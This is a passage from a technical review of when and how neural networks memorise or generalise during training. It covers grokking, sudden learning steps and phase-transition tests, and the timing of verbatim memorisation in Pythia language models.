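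The delay here occurs without weight decay, and weight decay can even prevent generalisation. If the decay strength is $\lambda$, $\theta$ settles at $1-\lambda/(\varepsilon q)$, or at zero if that is negative. In this example, $\lambda$ = 0.001 is enough to eliminate the reliable part. The model also fails when $d$ exceeds $n$, because the random numbers can then fit every label, leaving no error from which to learn $\theta$.

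### Can the weight norm predict the delay?

If weight decay drives the change from one solution to the other, the length of the delay should be predictable. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, derive

$$T_{\text{gen}}-T_{\text{mem}} = \frac{C}{\eta\lambda}\ln\frac{\lVert\theta_{\text{mem}}\rVert^2}{\lVert\theta_{\text{gen}}\rVert^2}$$

for training with weight decay, where $C$ stays within fixed limits, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay, and the two norms belong to the memorising and generalising networks. Weight decay multiplies every weight by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step, so the norm shrinks exponentially, and the delay is the time it takes to shrink far enough. If $\eta\lambda$ = 0.001 and the squared norm has to fall tenfold, the delay is about 2,300 steps times $C$.

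In 293 runs, the delay varied as predicted with weight decay, learning rate and the norm ratio. A method based on the law predicted the delay with an average error of 35%. Truong and colleagues also claim to prove that grokking requires the norm to fall. The proof assumes regularised training, so it does not rule out the rising norm that Kumar and colleagues observed.

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, fitted a formula to 297 runs that grokked, on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97:

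$$T_{\text{gen}} \propto H^{-0.27}\,D^{-2.04}\,\eta^{-0.50}\,\lambda^{-0.64}$$

Here $H$ is the network's width and $D$ is the fraction of the table used for training. Doubling the data shortens the time to generalise by a factor of about 4, while doubling the width shortens it by a factor of only 1.2. By the delay law, doubling either $\eta$ or $\lambda$ should halve the delay, but in Kataria's fit it shortens the time to generalise by a factor of only 1.4 or 1.6. The two results concern different times and different networks, so they don't directly contradict, but the law's exponents may not hold for other set-ups.

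Kataria found that the norm fell between memorisation and generalisation in all 14 sampled runs with a clear delay, typically to 42% of its earlier value. But the norm at memorisation did not predict when the network would generalise. A falling norm is evidently common in grokking under weight decay, but *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes its causal role as unclear.

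Kataria also conjectures that networks cannot generalise if weight decay is below a critical strength, since nearly all runs with $\lambda$ of at least 1 grokked, compared with fewer than 60% at 0.1. But the runs ended at 150,000 steps, so some that failed might have generalised later, as Power and colleagues' network did.

### Timing the two processes separately

Most of these accounts involve two speeds, one for memorising and one for finding the rule. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) measured these speeds in separate runs. They timed how long transformers of different sizes took to generalise on division modulo a prime $p$, and how long they took to fit an equally large training set with random labels.

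Larger transformers memorised and generalised faster, but the time to memorise fell more steeply with size. For $p$ = 113, the fitted formulas give about 880 epochs to memorise and 170 to generalise at 150,000 weights. At 400,000 weights, they give about 25 epochs to memorise and 57 to generalise. The smaller transformer should therefore generalise without a delay, and the larger one should memorise first. Across ten primes, the size at which the two times crossed had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the size at which grokking became consistent, although grokking typically began at a size 32% smaller.

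Some small transformers generalised immediately even though they had enough capacity to memorise the training set. Capacity alone therefore does not determine the order.

The formulas also predict that consistent grokking should disappear above $p \approx 168$. Larger primes give larger tables, which take longer to memorise, and above this threshold no size of transformer should memorise faster than it generalises. In tests at larger primes, consistent grokking became rarer, with a few cases up to $p$ = 191 and none at 193, 197 or 199. The prediction was roughly right outside the range of the fitted data. One weakness is that the time to generalise comes from runs in which the network may also have been memorising.

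*Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (Lee and No, 2026) measured memorisation and generalisation in the same run. Its transformers received two short DNA-like strings and computed a table of 36 scores for aligning them. Each correct table came with four random bits that the network could only memorise. With few examples, the network fitted the tables and the random bits over similar periods and generalised poorly. With more examples, it fitted the tables first, although they are much longer, and took longer to memorise the random bits. More data can therefore change the order even when the task and network stay the same.

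### When wrong labels come first

In Liu and Lu's experiments, networks learned wrong labels early in training. They trained two-layer networks on half of the sums modulo 113, with some answers replaced by random wrong ones, and used the whole training set at every step. In the first epochs, accuracy rose somewhat faster on the wrong labels than on the correct ones. This happened with four optimisers, and the gap was wider when fewer labels were wrong. Accuracy on unseen sums improved much later, as in ordinary grokking.

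To explain the order, Liu and Lu compare how much one small step lowers the loss per example in each group:

$$s_c = \frac{g_c\cdot(g_c+g_n)}{N_c}, \qquad s_n = \frac{g_n\cdot(g_c+g_n)}{N_n}$$

Here $g_c$ and $g_n$ are the summed gradients of the $N_c$ correctly labelled and $N_n$ wrongly labelled examples. At the start of training, they partly conflict ($g_c\cdot g_n$ is negative), but the gradient step still improves the network's fit to both groups. Liu and Lu argue that each wrong label gets a stronger push because there are fewer wrong labels than correct ones.

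The small number of wrong labels cannot be the whole reason. The conflict term is the same in both formulas, so dividing it by the smaller $N_n$ puts the wrong labels at a disadvantage. For $s_n$ to be larger, $g_c\cdot g_c/N_c$ must be smaller than $g_n\cdot g_n/N_n$, so correct examples must reinforce each other less than wrong ones do.

In modular addition, this is probably because two different sums that share a number, such as 5 + 9 and 5 + 20, always have different correct answers. Before the network has useful features, these sums activate similar neurons but push them towards different outputs. If the network starts by giving all 113 answers equal probability, the dot product of two examples' output errors is −1/113 when their labels differ and 112/113 when they agree. Random labels agree about once in 113 times, so their dot product averages about zero, whereas for two correct sums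 that share a number it is always negative. Each correct sum shares a number with roughly 100 other correct sums when few labels are wrong, and with fewer as the share of wrong labels rises, which would also explain why the gap narrows with more noise.

Liu and Lu report the same order on MNIST, but their result is not good evidence that the network fitted wrong labels first, because a network that had memorised nothing would give almost the same figures. After one epoch with 5% wrong labels, their network matched 10.87% of the wrong labels and 2.86% of the correct ones. One epoch later, the figures were 6.47% and 46.29%. If a network gives the correct class 2.86% of the time, the other 97.14% of its answers are spread over nine wrong classes, so it should match a random wrong label 97.14/9 = 10.8% of the time. The same calculation gives 6.0% for the second epoch, and it fits the runs with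 20% wrong labels just as closely. It assumes that the wrong labels were drawn evenly from the other nine classes, as in the arithmetic task.

Liu and Lu also expect the effect to weaken or disappear with small batches, because each batch contains different wrong labels. Their arithmetic experiments show that networks do not always memorise wrong labels late. A network starts learning the correct labels earlier only if they share something it can pick up quickly.

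The networks eventually learned the rule, even when their outputs didn't show it. Networks that add modulo 113 tend to develop weights that vary as waves, like the sines and cosines that Nanda and colleagues found. Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights and deleted the rest. When 80% of the training labels were wrong, the filtered network still answered unseen sums almost perfectly, while the deleted frequencies on their own mostly reproduced the wrong labels.

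Designing the filter requires knowing that the solution is periodic, but the filter probably doesn't supply the rule. The network can add correctly only if the waves for the two inputs and the output are also aligned in a particular way, and the filter doesn't change the alignment learned in training. Selecting whole neurons worked much worse, which suggests that most neurons contribute to both the rule and the memorised answers.

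### What sets the order

Du and colleagues also studied addition, but their networks learned the true answers long before the wrong labels. The set-ups differ in several ways, including the type of network, but the difference between the rules may explain much of the contrast. In ordinary addition, one number narrows down the sum. If the first number is 4,500 and the second lies between 1,000 and 4,999, the sum must begin with a digit from 5 to 9. With addition modulo 113, one number alone leaves all 113 answers equally likely. The network has to combine both numbers to do better than chance, as with the high-leap rules that Abbe and colleagues studied.

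So and colleagues tested whether such partial clues help in a simpler task, where each cell in a row becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. Over all possible inputs, neither neighbour predicts the result by itself, but in a limited sample one of them may do so slightly by chance. When they biased the training data to contain these clues, the network generalised faster, even though they tested it on unbiased data. Training took longer when they balanced the data to remove the clues.

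These chance clues weaken as the dataset grows, which may explain why generalisation in the string-alignment task was fastest with an intermediate amount of data. More examples usually give a rule more support and slow memorisation, so they tend to favour generalising first, but they do not always make the rule faster to learn.

Regularisation affects which solution lasts. In ordinary grokking, the rule can replace the memorised answers because it gives the same outputs on the training set, and weight decay favours the rule if it needs a smaller norm. A wrong label contradicts the rule, so the network can keep fitting it only by storing it as an exception. Stronger weight decay can make the penalty for storing the exception outweigh the benefit of fitting the label. In Liu and Lu's experiments, networks had to be larger to fit all the wrong labels when weight decay was stronger, and those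 that were too small often gave the true answers instead.

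## Why does learning sometimes arrive as a sudden step?

A sudden step in a training curve may come from how researchers score the network. In the solvable model, for instance, training accuracy jumped from 95% to 100% although every weight changed smoothly. Other steps appear under any reasonable score, because the network has left a flat region of the loss or finished forming a mechanism the task requires. A few may be phase transitions in the physicist's sense, but that stronger claim needs evidence from systems of several sizes.

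### Scores that turn gradual change into a jump

The argument about scoring became prominent in a debate about the size of language models rather than their training time. Researchers had reported "emergent abilities", which small models lack and larger ones suddenly have. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that most of these jumps came from the choice of metric. More than 92% of the emergent abilities others had listed for BIG-Bench, a large collection of test tasks, appeared under two metrics. One gives credit only if the whole answer matches exactly, and the other gives a multiple-choice answer full marks or none.

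Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the same arithmetic outputs from the GPT-3 family. For answers of four or five digits, accuracy jumped as the models got larger, but the number of wrong digits fell smoothly. They also enlarged the test set and found that small models, which had seemed unable to do the task, scored above chance. A model that is right once in 1,000 attempts will usually score zero on a test of 100 questions.

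As the earlier example of a 50-token passage showed, exact-match scoring can also create a jump during training. To see when the jump comes, suppose the chance of an error on each token falls as $e^{-t}$, so that the model produces an answer of $L$ tokens with probability

$$(1-e^{-t})^L$$

For a single token, this probability passes 10% at $t$ = 0.1 and 90% at $t$ = 2.3. For 50 tokens, it passes 10% at $t$ = 3.1 and 90% at $t$ = 6.2. The probability of the longer answer starts to rise much later, but no more steeply. The rise looks like a step because it follows a long stretch near zero. If scoring is the whole cause, the single-token curve predicts when the probability will rise for answers of every length, and a plot of the answer's log-probability has no flat stretch.

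Some jumps remain when the metric is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) evaluated intermediate training checkpoints on two multiple-choice tests. Accuracy, the probability of the correct choice and the squared error of the predicted probabilities all began to improve only when the training loss fell below a certain value. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects that tasks such as modular arithmetic still show discontinuities after a change of metric. It also questions how Schaeffer and colleagues counted jumps, since four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would fall below their threshold for emergence.

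*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) offers a different explanation for the jumps between model sizes. The researchers trained hundreds of small transformers on addition, using different random seeds, then tested them on longer numbers than any in the training data. At many sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, success and failure, and the share of successes rose gradually with size. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous score, the highest loss on any token of the answer, so in this experiment each network did either have the ability or lack it. A jump between two sizes may therefore mean only that the one run at each size landed in a different cluster.

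### Leaving a saddle point

Even the loss, which is a continuous score, often stays flat for a long time and then drops. One cause is a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss decreases in some direction. Gradient descent moves slowly near a saddle point because its steps are proportional to the gradient.

Two weights are enough to show this. Let the network output $abx$ for an input $x$, and let the correct output be $x$ itself. With the loss $\frac12(1-ab)^2$, gradient descent gives

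$$\frac{da}{dt} = b(1-ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a(1-ab)$$

Each weight's growth depends on the size of the other, so if both start near zero, neither grows much. If they start equal, their product $w = ab$ follows

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = 2w(1-w), \qquad w(t) = \frac{1}{1+(1/w_0-1)\,e^{-2t}}$$

where $w_0$ is the starting value. The network has learned the task when $w$ reaches 1.

| Starting value of $w$ | Time to 10% | Time to 50% | Time to 90% | Rise from 10% to 90% |
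|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ | 1.2 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 5.8 | 6.9 | 8.0 | 2.2 |
| $10^{-12}$ | 12.7 | 13.8 | 14.9 | 2.2 |

Reducing the starting value of $w$ from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-12}$ doubles the wait but leaves the rise unchanged. The network is also learning throughout the wait. Starting from $10^{-6}$, $w$ grows about 3,000-fold by $t = 4$, but the loss falls by only 0.6%. On a logarithmic scale, $w$ climbs in a straight line and then levels off, with no step.

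A network with a single weight would follow $dw/dt = 1-w$ and start improving at once. Its rise from 10% to 90% would also take 2.2 time units, so the second layer delays the rise without making it faster.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived this behaviour for deep linear networks. The layers of such a network only multiply and add, so together they compute nothing that a single layer could not, but they learn in a different way. Saxe and colleagues split the relation between inputs and outputs into separate patterns, each with a strength $s$. For suitable starting weights, the patterns do not interfere, and the network's version of each one, $u$, follows

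$$\tau\frac{du}{dt} = 2u(s-u)$$

where $\tau$ is one over the learning rate. From a small starting value $\epsilon$, learning a pattern takes a time of about $(\tau/s)\ln(s/\epsilon)$, so the strong patterns come first. With $\tau$ = 1 and a start of $10^{-6}$, a pattern of strength 1 is half learned at $t$ = 6.9 and one of strength 0.5 at $t$ = 13.1. The loss falls in two steps with a plateau between them.

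In simulations, linear networks with small random starting weights roughly followed the formula, and so did a nonlinear network on the same task. Saxe and colleagues warn that the nonlinear match probably depends on the task. A follow-up, *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), contrasts these S-shaped curves with shallow networks' curves, which approach their final values exponentially from the start.

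Under the rate explanation, saddle points can produce plateaus. A pattern specific to one training example is weak, so its $s$ is small. At $s$ = 0.01, with the same starting value, the network reaches the halfway point at about $t$ = 460. But the rise from 10% to 90% takes $2.2/s$, so it also lengthens, to about 220. A saddle point can therefore explain why memorisation comes late, but if the memorised answers all appear within a few steps, something else must make the change look so fast, such as a pass-or-fail score.

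One sign of a saddle point in a real run would be a component that grows exponentially, starting well before the loss drops. Larger starting weights should also make the drop come earlier, but only by an amount that depends on the logarithm of the factor by which the weights are increased.

### Waiting for a missing component

Sometimes a network can make little progress on one thing until it has learned another. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied such a case in *How do language models learn facts?*, using biographies of 64,000 invented people. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, such as birthplace, employer and university subject. The training program wrote a new biography each time, using 20 sentence templates per attribute in shuffled order. The researchers kept five more templates for testing, so a model could not succeed by reciting sentences. It still had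 to memorise facts about each person that nothing else in the data implied, but not the wording of any one text.

Researchers trained a transformer with eight layers and 44 million weights for 16,000 steps. It quickly learned how common each attribute value was. Its loss then stayed at the level of a model that predicts from these frequencies alone, for example by giving each of the 100 university subjects a 1% chance. After this plateau, the loss fell as the model learned what each person had studied. At about the same time, it started giving confident wrong answers about people who were not in its training data. The plateau's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people, which the researchers varied from 4,000 to 256,000.

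Zucchet and colleagues argue that the model first had to build attention circuits that connect an attribute to the right name. If the model fails to predict that James Frida Zhu studied statistics, training has to correct this by changing how it processes his name. Until attention links the answer's position to the name, much of the error signal goes to irrelevant words. Attention to the name did increase during the plateau, but this correlation alone doesn't establish their explanation.

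To test causation, they trained a reference model and saved checkpoints. They then trained a new model from the same initial weights, replacing its attention patterns with those a checkpoint produced for the same text. Patterns from after the plateau removed the plateau altogether. Within the plateau, later patterns generally helped more than earlier ones. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than untrained ones, probably because the reference model was then attending to the words that indicate the type of attribute, which is enough to learn the frequencies.

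Trained attention patterns are evidently enough to end the plateau. But the experiment inserted them in every layer, so it does not identify a particular circuit. The plateau also appeared in a network that used recurrence (passing a running summary along the text) instead of attention, so the missing component can take other forms.

The plateau was also shorter when some people appeared in the data more often than others. The researchers also tried training on a small group before moving on to everyone. With 128,000 people, the model trained this way ended with 94.92% accuracy. To check whether it had benefited only from having fewer people to learn, they trained another model on 83,000 people throughout. That model scored 97.72% on its own group, equivalent to 63.26% on all 128,000. What a model builds while learning about the first group therefore seems to help with the rest, which would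 not happen if each fact grew at its own independent rate.

*Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (Wang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of the same plateau. In its simplified one-layer transformer, every token in the prompt adds support for each possible answer, weighted by the attention on that token. Training adjusts this support faster for tokens that occur often and receive more attention. Template words such as "was born in" occur in many biographies, so the model learns their contribution early and answers from the template alone. Each name is much rarer, so the model learns its contribution later. A correct answer needs the contributions of all the relevant tokens, so the plateau lasts until the model has learned the slowest one.

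To check this, they compared checkpoints of Pythia-160M, a small language model, from during and after the plateau. Within each template, the model's answers varied less from person to person during the plateau than after it, as the theory predicts. But Zucchet and colleagues' account predicts the same, so the result does not favour either explanation.

Token frequency alone also cannot explain why the plateau lasted longer when there were more people. Zucchet and colleagues drew first names from a fixed list of 900, so each first name appeared in roughly one biography in 900 whether there were 4,000 people or 256,000. Only full names became rarer as the number of people grew, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not cover how a model combines several tokens into one concept.

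A missing component and a saddle point may be two descriptions of the same event. In Wang and colleagues' equations, the support from a token grows in proportion to the attention on it, and the attention grows with the support, much as $a$ and $b$ drive each other in the two-weight network. Fixing $b$ at 1 would remove the delay in that network, just as trained attention patterns removed the plateau. Supplying a component from another run therefore shows which missing component was delaying learning, but doesn't rule out a saddle point. Experiments that make the component form earlier or later use the same logic.

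### Phase transitions in the physicist's sense

Water freezes at a sharply defined temperature because a glass of it contains about $10^{25}$ molecules. In a cluster of a few dozen molecules, freezing happens over a range of temperatures. A phase transition is perfectly sharp only in an infinitely large system, so a steep curve from one network is not evidence of a phase transition. Finite-size scaling is a set of tests for whether the change sharpens with system size in the way theory predicts.

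Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, applied these tests to transformers learning addition modulo $p$. They treated $p$ as the size of the system, kept the network the same, and varied $f$, the fraction of the addition table in the training set. They also needed an order parameter, a quantity that is low on one side of the transition and high on the other. They chose

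$$m = \ln\frac{\text{variance of the activations along the top five directions}}{\text{variance along all other directions}}$$

measured on sums outside the training set. It rises when the network organises its activations around a few strong patterns. They trained networks from 50 random starts for each combination of 13 primes, from 53 to 251, and ten values of $f$.

As $p$ increased, the change from low to high $m$ became steeper and settled near a common value of $f$. The next test uses the Binder cumulant,

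$$U_4 = 1-\frac{\langle m^4\rangle}{3\langle m^2\rangle^2}$$

where the brackets mean an average over the 50 runs. This number describes the shape of the distribution of $m$ and does not depend on its units. At a phase transition that shape should be about the same for every system size, so the curves of $U_4$ against $f$ should all cross near one point. They crossed at around $f$ = 0.39.

Bi and colleagues then measured how much $m$ varied between runs. In a phase transition, the peak of this variation keeps growing as a power of the size, but in a smooth crossover it levels off. The power law fitted better by 11.4 points on the Akaike information criterion, a standard score for comparing models. A difference of 10 points is usually large. In a second experiment with primes up to 397, the difference grew to 16.8 points and the crossings lay closer together, around $f$ = 0.42.

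The experiments did not establish whether the transition was first-order or continuous. The order parameter jumps in a first-order transition, such as freezing, but changes without a jump in a continuous one. If the transition is first-order, some runs near the boundary should fall in each phase. For the two largest primes, $U_4$ dipped below zero, which suggests a jump, but the runs did not split into two groups.

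The evidence for some kind of transition is fairly good, though the largest $p$ is only 7.5 times the smallest and the researchers tested only one formula for levelling off. More importantly for questions of timing, they looked for a transition as the amount of data changed, and averaged $m$ over the last 40 checkpoints of each run. The result therefore describes where networks end up, and does not establish that the moment of generalisation within a run is a phase transition. Some networks below the boundary might also have generalised later, because the researchers stopped every run by 40,000 steps and Power and colleagues found that generalisation takes much longer with less data.

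*Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (2026) describes a cleaner case, in which a model learns to imitate a "teacher" network. The Binder curves for different model sizes cross at one critical step size, and as the model grows, its overlap with the teacher approaches the theoretical value. Here too, the transition depends on a training setting rather than elapsed time.

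*Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) does address time. It also takes $p$ as the size and predicts that, in rescaled training time, the width of the transition shrinks as

$$\Delta t \propto p^{-1/\nu}$$

where $\nu$ is a constant from the theory. Across 350 runs, the value of $\nu$ that best lined up the accuracy curves for different $p$ was close to the predicted one. This is more direct evidence about the step itself, although Bi and colleagues argue that test accuracy is a poor order parameter because it does not measure how the network's internal representations are organised.

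How fast the step sharpens as the network grows matters because a saddle point can also produce some sharpening. Suppose $w$ in the two-weight model starts at $1/N$ for a network of size $N$. The rise always takes 2.2 time units, while the wait grows as $\frac12\ln N$, so the rise takes up a smaller share of the run as $N$ grows. But increasing $N$ from $10^6$ to $10^{12}$ only halves the ratio of rise to wait. Under a power law with $\nu = 2$, the same increase would make the transition a thousand times narrower.

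Ping Wang (2026), in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, measures how far disturbances spread through the gradients and defines network size as the number of weights. The exponent relating this spread to network size rose from 0.90 before the step to 1.20 after it. However, the main task has only four examples, all in the training set, so it cannot show delayed generalisation. The exponent also changed gradually during training, and the analysis does not show that the step sharpens in larger networks.

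### Steps that an average hides

A pass-or-fail score can make gradual improvement look like a sudden step, and averaging can hide steps that do occur. A deep linear network learns patterns of different strengths in separate steps, but these come at different times, so their sum may look smooth. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) reports something similar in BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. In one altered training run, the model's ability to use contexts of different lengths improved in steps, while its overall validation loss declined gradually.

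*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) presents a method for finding such steps without knowing in advance which skills to look for. The method selects directions in weight space where the loss has high curvature. It estimates how much of the change in each token's loss came from movement along each direction, then groups tokens whose losses changed at similar times.

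They tested the method on a three-layer transformer learning to add three-digit numbers, where one skill is carrying a 1 from the previous digit. When they grouped tokens by their ordinary loss curves, at most 51.4% of the tokens in any group involved a carry. With the new method, one group reached 97.3%. This comparison somewhat favours the new method, because it forms separate groups for every direction and so has more chances to produce one in which nearly all tokens involve a carry. In a small model trained on Wikipedia, the method also found groups of tokens with a recognisable grammatical role, such as "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

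Kangaslahti and colleagues count a breakthrough as hidden if it begins after the average loss has flattened, which happens at step 1,000 in the addition task. They found hidden breakthroughs in 35.5% of their groups, but in none of the groups based on ordinary loss curves. However, they date a breakthrough by the point where the curve accelerates most, and even a gradual curve has such a point, so the 35.5% figure is better evidence that learning continues unseen after the average flattens than that it happens suddenly.

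Average accuracy can also hide sudden steps in how a network learns wrong labels. Accuracy on 2,000 mislabelled sums could climb slowly even if the probability of each wrong answer rose sharply within a few training steps, as long as the rises came at different times. Testing this would require plotting the probability for each example separately, using closely spaced checkpoints.

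## When in training do language models memorise text?

In the experiments on wrong labels, the networks trained on the same examples repeatedly. Du and colleagues' transformer had trained on each wrong sum about 250 times before it began to output the wrong answers. In pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text, developers usually have so much text that the model passes over it only about once. The model trains on most passages once or a few times, and later training can overwrite what it learned from them. The timing of memorisation therefore depends on how often and how recently the model has trained on a passage, as well as on how far the run has progressed.

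Training in a single pass also removes the gap between training loss and validation loss that usually signals memorisation. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports that this gap opens when copying begins in small text diffusion models, which see the same text thousands of times. In a single pass, the model computes its loss on each batch before learning from it, so the training loss behaves like a validation loss.

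Most of the evidence comes from Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. Their developers trained them on the same text in the same order and published many checkpoints. Each run lasted 143,000 steps, with 1,024 sequences of about 2,000 tokens per step. The versions trained on deduplicated text finished their first pass through it at about step 95,000.

### Repetition against forgetting

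In the solvable model, each example had its own perpendicular direction, so training on other examples could not disturb what the model had stored about it. But real passages share words and features. Ghosal and colleagues prove that, in a simplified network, the memory of a repeated sequence fades as training continues on other text, and that the fading depends on how similar the neuron activations are across texts.

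A rough calculation shows what this does to timing. Suppose each copy of a passage adds one unit to what the model has stored about it, and training on other text halves that amount every $h$ steps. If a copy arrives every $g$ steps, the amount just after each copy levels off at

$$\frac{1}{1-2^{-g/h}}$$

With $h$ = 10,000, a passage that recurs every 1,000 steps builds up to 14.9 units, while one that recurs every 50,000 steps never exceeds 1.03. If the model needs 10 units to recite a passage, it first recites the frequent one at the sixteenth copy and never recites the rare one. If the copies stop after the frequent passage has levelled off, the model can no longer recite it about 5,800 steps later.

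The curves in *Hubble* (2025) have this general shape. For passages inserted 256 times, memorisation scores rose while the model was still seeing copies, peaked after the last one and then decayed. But the halving time is unlikely to stay constant. *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs* (2024) reports that models trained on a series of random strings forgot the earlier ones, but more slowly as they memorised more strings. In *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022), Tirumala and colleagues tracked how much of a special batch of text a model remembered during later training. The change in this amount shrank exponentially from one epoch to the next, which suggests that forgetting stops at some floor.

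### Early signs in Pythia

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) carried out the most detailed study of timing, *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*. They examined six Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion weights. They counted a sequence as memorised if the finished model, given its first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. They call a memorised sequence "recited" if it occurs more than five times in the training data and "recollected" if it occurs five times or fewer. For each model they sampled 32 sequences of each kind and two control groups of 32 sequences that occurred about as often in the training data but that the model could not reproduce.

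In the model with a billion weights, the loss on recited sequences diverged from the loss on the controls by about step 256, and the loss on recollected sequences did so by about step 1,000, both within the first 1% of training. By step 10,000 the model's top prediction was correct for more than 80% of the tokens in the memorised sequences, almost double the share for the controls. Its scores first levelled off between steps 5,000 and 10,000 on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers the grammatical sentence in a nearly identical pair. Eichin and colleagues conclude that memorisation develops alongside or even before basic grammar.

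Exact reproduction appears later than these token scores because all 32 tokens must be right. But the control groups show that a model can get about 40% of tokens right in text it has not memorised, so it can achieve much of the early token accuracy without memorisation.

The early separation for the rare sequences is probably not memorisation in Feldman's sense. The training data are shuffled, so a sequence with five copies has only about a 5% chance of appearing by step 1,000, and about a 43% chance by step 10,000. Unless the data contain many near-copies that the count missed, the model had not yet trained on most of these sequences when their loss separated from the controls, so they must have been easier to predict from the start. Recited sequences can have far more copies, but a sequence needs about 370 to appear once on average by step 256.

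The control groups don't remove this problem, because the researchers sorted sequences by what the finished model could reproduce, and predictable text is easier to reproduce. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) suggests the problem is large. For the biggest OPT and Llama models, 55–90% of sequences the usual test would label memorised were statistically common text.

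### How other text overwrites a passage

Eichin and colleagues also asked why some sequences need many copies. They split the change in a sequence's loss at each step into contributions from different parts of the weight update. For any one part,

$$\text{change in loss} = -\lVert\Phi\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert\cos(\Phi,u)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the gradient of the sequence's loss, averaged along the path from the old weights to the new ones, and $u$ is the part of the update being considered, which the optimiser subtracts from the weights. The first factor, sensitivity, is how strongly the loss reacts when the weights move. The second is the size of the update. The third, alignment, runs from 1, when the update points in the best direction for this sequence, to −1, when it points in the worst. With a sensitivity of 2 and an update of size 0.01, an alignment of 0.35 lowers the loss by 0.007, and an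 alignment of −0.35 raises it by the same amount.

The main differences between the groups were in alignment. These are averages for the billion-weight model over most of training.

| Group | Copies | Alignment with the sequence's own update | Alignment with updates from other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recited | More than 5 | 0.3 to 0.4 | Negative from step 256, and falling |
| Recollected | Up to 5 | About 0.25 | Near zero |
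| Both control groups | Either | About 0.18 | Near zero |

Training on a copy of a recited sequence lowers the loss on that sequence efficiently, but weight decay and training on other text keep raising it again. The model retains the sequence only if further copies keep offsetting these increases, most of which arise in the lowest layers. Other text barely raises the loss on recollected sequences, which according to Eichin and colleagues is why a few copies are enough to memorise them.

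That explanation of the rare sequences is less secure. The control groups also show near-zero alignment, and one would expect the same of text that the model predicts well from general knowledge, since there is then no special memory to overwrite. The result for recited sequences is harder to explain this way.

The measurements are also approximate. Eichin and colleagues did not have the actual updates, so they simulated one at each checkpoint, using text from the end of the training data with the chosen sequences added. Pythia's developers had not published the optimiser's internal state, so the researchers left out momentum, which carries earlier gradients forward, and estimated the scaling that Adam applies to each weight. They were also unable to re-extract 10–20% of the sequences on an existing list of memorised text, which they attribute to small numerical differences between computers.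 This suggests that an exact 32-token match is a fragile measure.

An intervention supports the analysis. According to the contributions, certain weights had done most to lower the loss on the memorised sequences. Setting these weights to zero, about 0.002% of those outside the embeddings, stopped the billion-weight model from reciting the sequences and changed its loss on the controls by less than 0.1. The weights are evidently necessary for recitation, although the text may pass through them without being stored there.

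### Earlier results and the problem of prediction

*The Secret Sharer* (2018) reported that early in training, language models memorised rare secrets inserted in their training data, and that overtraining was not the cause. Tirumala and colleagues later found that larger models memorise faster and forget less. Eichin and colleagues also found that larger models forget less, but their results contradict the claim that larger models memorise faster.

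Researchers also disagree somewhat about how early one can tell which sequences a model will memorise. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023), Stella Biderman and colleagues tried to forecast this from smaller models and from partly trained ones. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) write in *Position* that the partly trained models worked better, but that neither method was good enough and the problem remains open. Eichin and colleagues report useful predictions much earlier. At step 10,000, a simple classifier that combined the loss with their alignment measures was right for 90.6% of sequences, compared with 84.4% for the loss alone.

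These results conflict less than they appear to. The new classifier was tested on only 128 sequences, half of them memorised, and it classified just eight more correctly than the loss did. In real training data, memorised sequences are rare. If they made up 1% of the data and the classifier were wrong on 9.4% of both memorised and non-memorised sequences, only about one in eleven of the sequences it flagged would be memorised.

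Memorisation during fine-tuning, the shorter stage that adapts a pretrained model to particular data, is easier to predict in advance. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) measured how well a pretrained model predicted each sequence and how much a single trial training step on that sequence would reduce the loss. They used these measurements and the outcome of one fine-tuning run to train a classifier, then applied it to new data. For a Pythia model fine-tuned on web text, the 1% of sequences that the classifier ranked as riskiest contained 94.6% of those the model memorised. For conversations with chatbots, the figure was only 7.2%.

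Borkar and colleagues excluded every memorised sequence that the pretrained model could already reproduce. Of the remaining memorised sequences, some had a low loss before fine-tuning, while others started high and dropped quickly after one step. A third group started high and dropped slowly, and was the hardest to predict. The loss before fine-tuning therefore still matters a good deal after the exclusion.

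### Can one exposure be enough?

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model memorises a passage after seeing it once. They continued training Pythia from step 80,000 and inserted a new passage in the first batch. The longest stretch the model could repeat peaked 25–100 steps later. Even for the model with 6.9 billion weights, this stretch averaged only 12 tokens with batches of 128, and it was shorter with larger batches. It was about five tokens for passages whose tokens had been shuffled.

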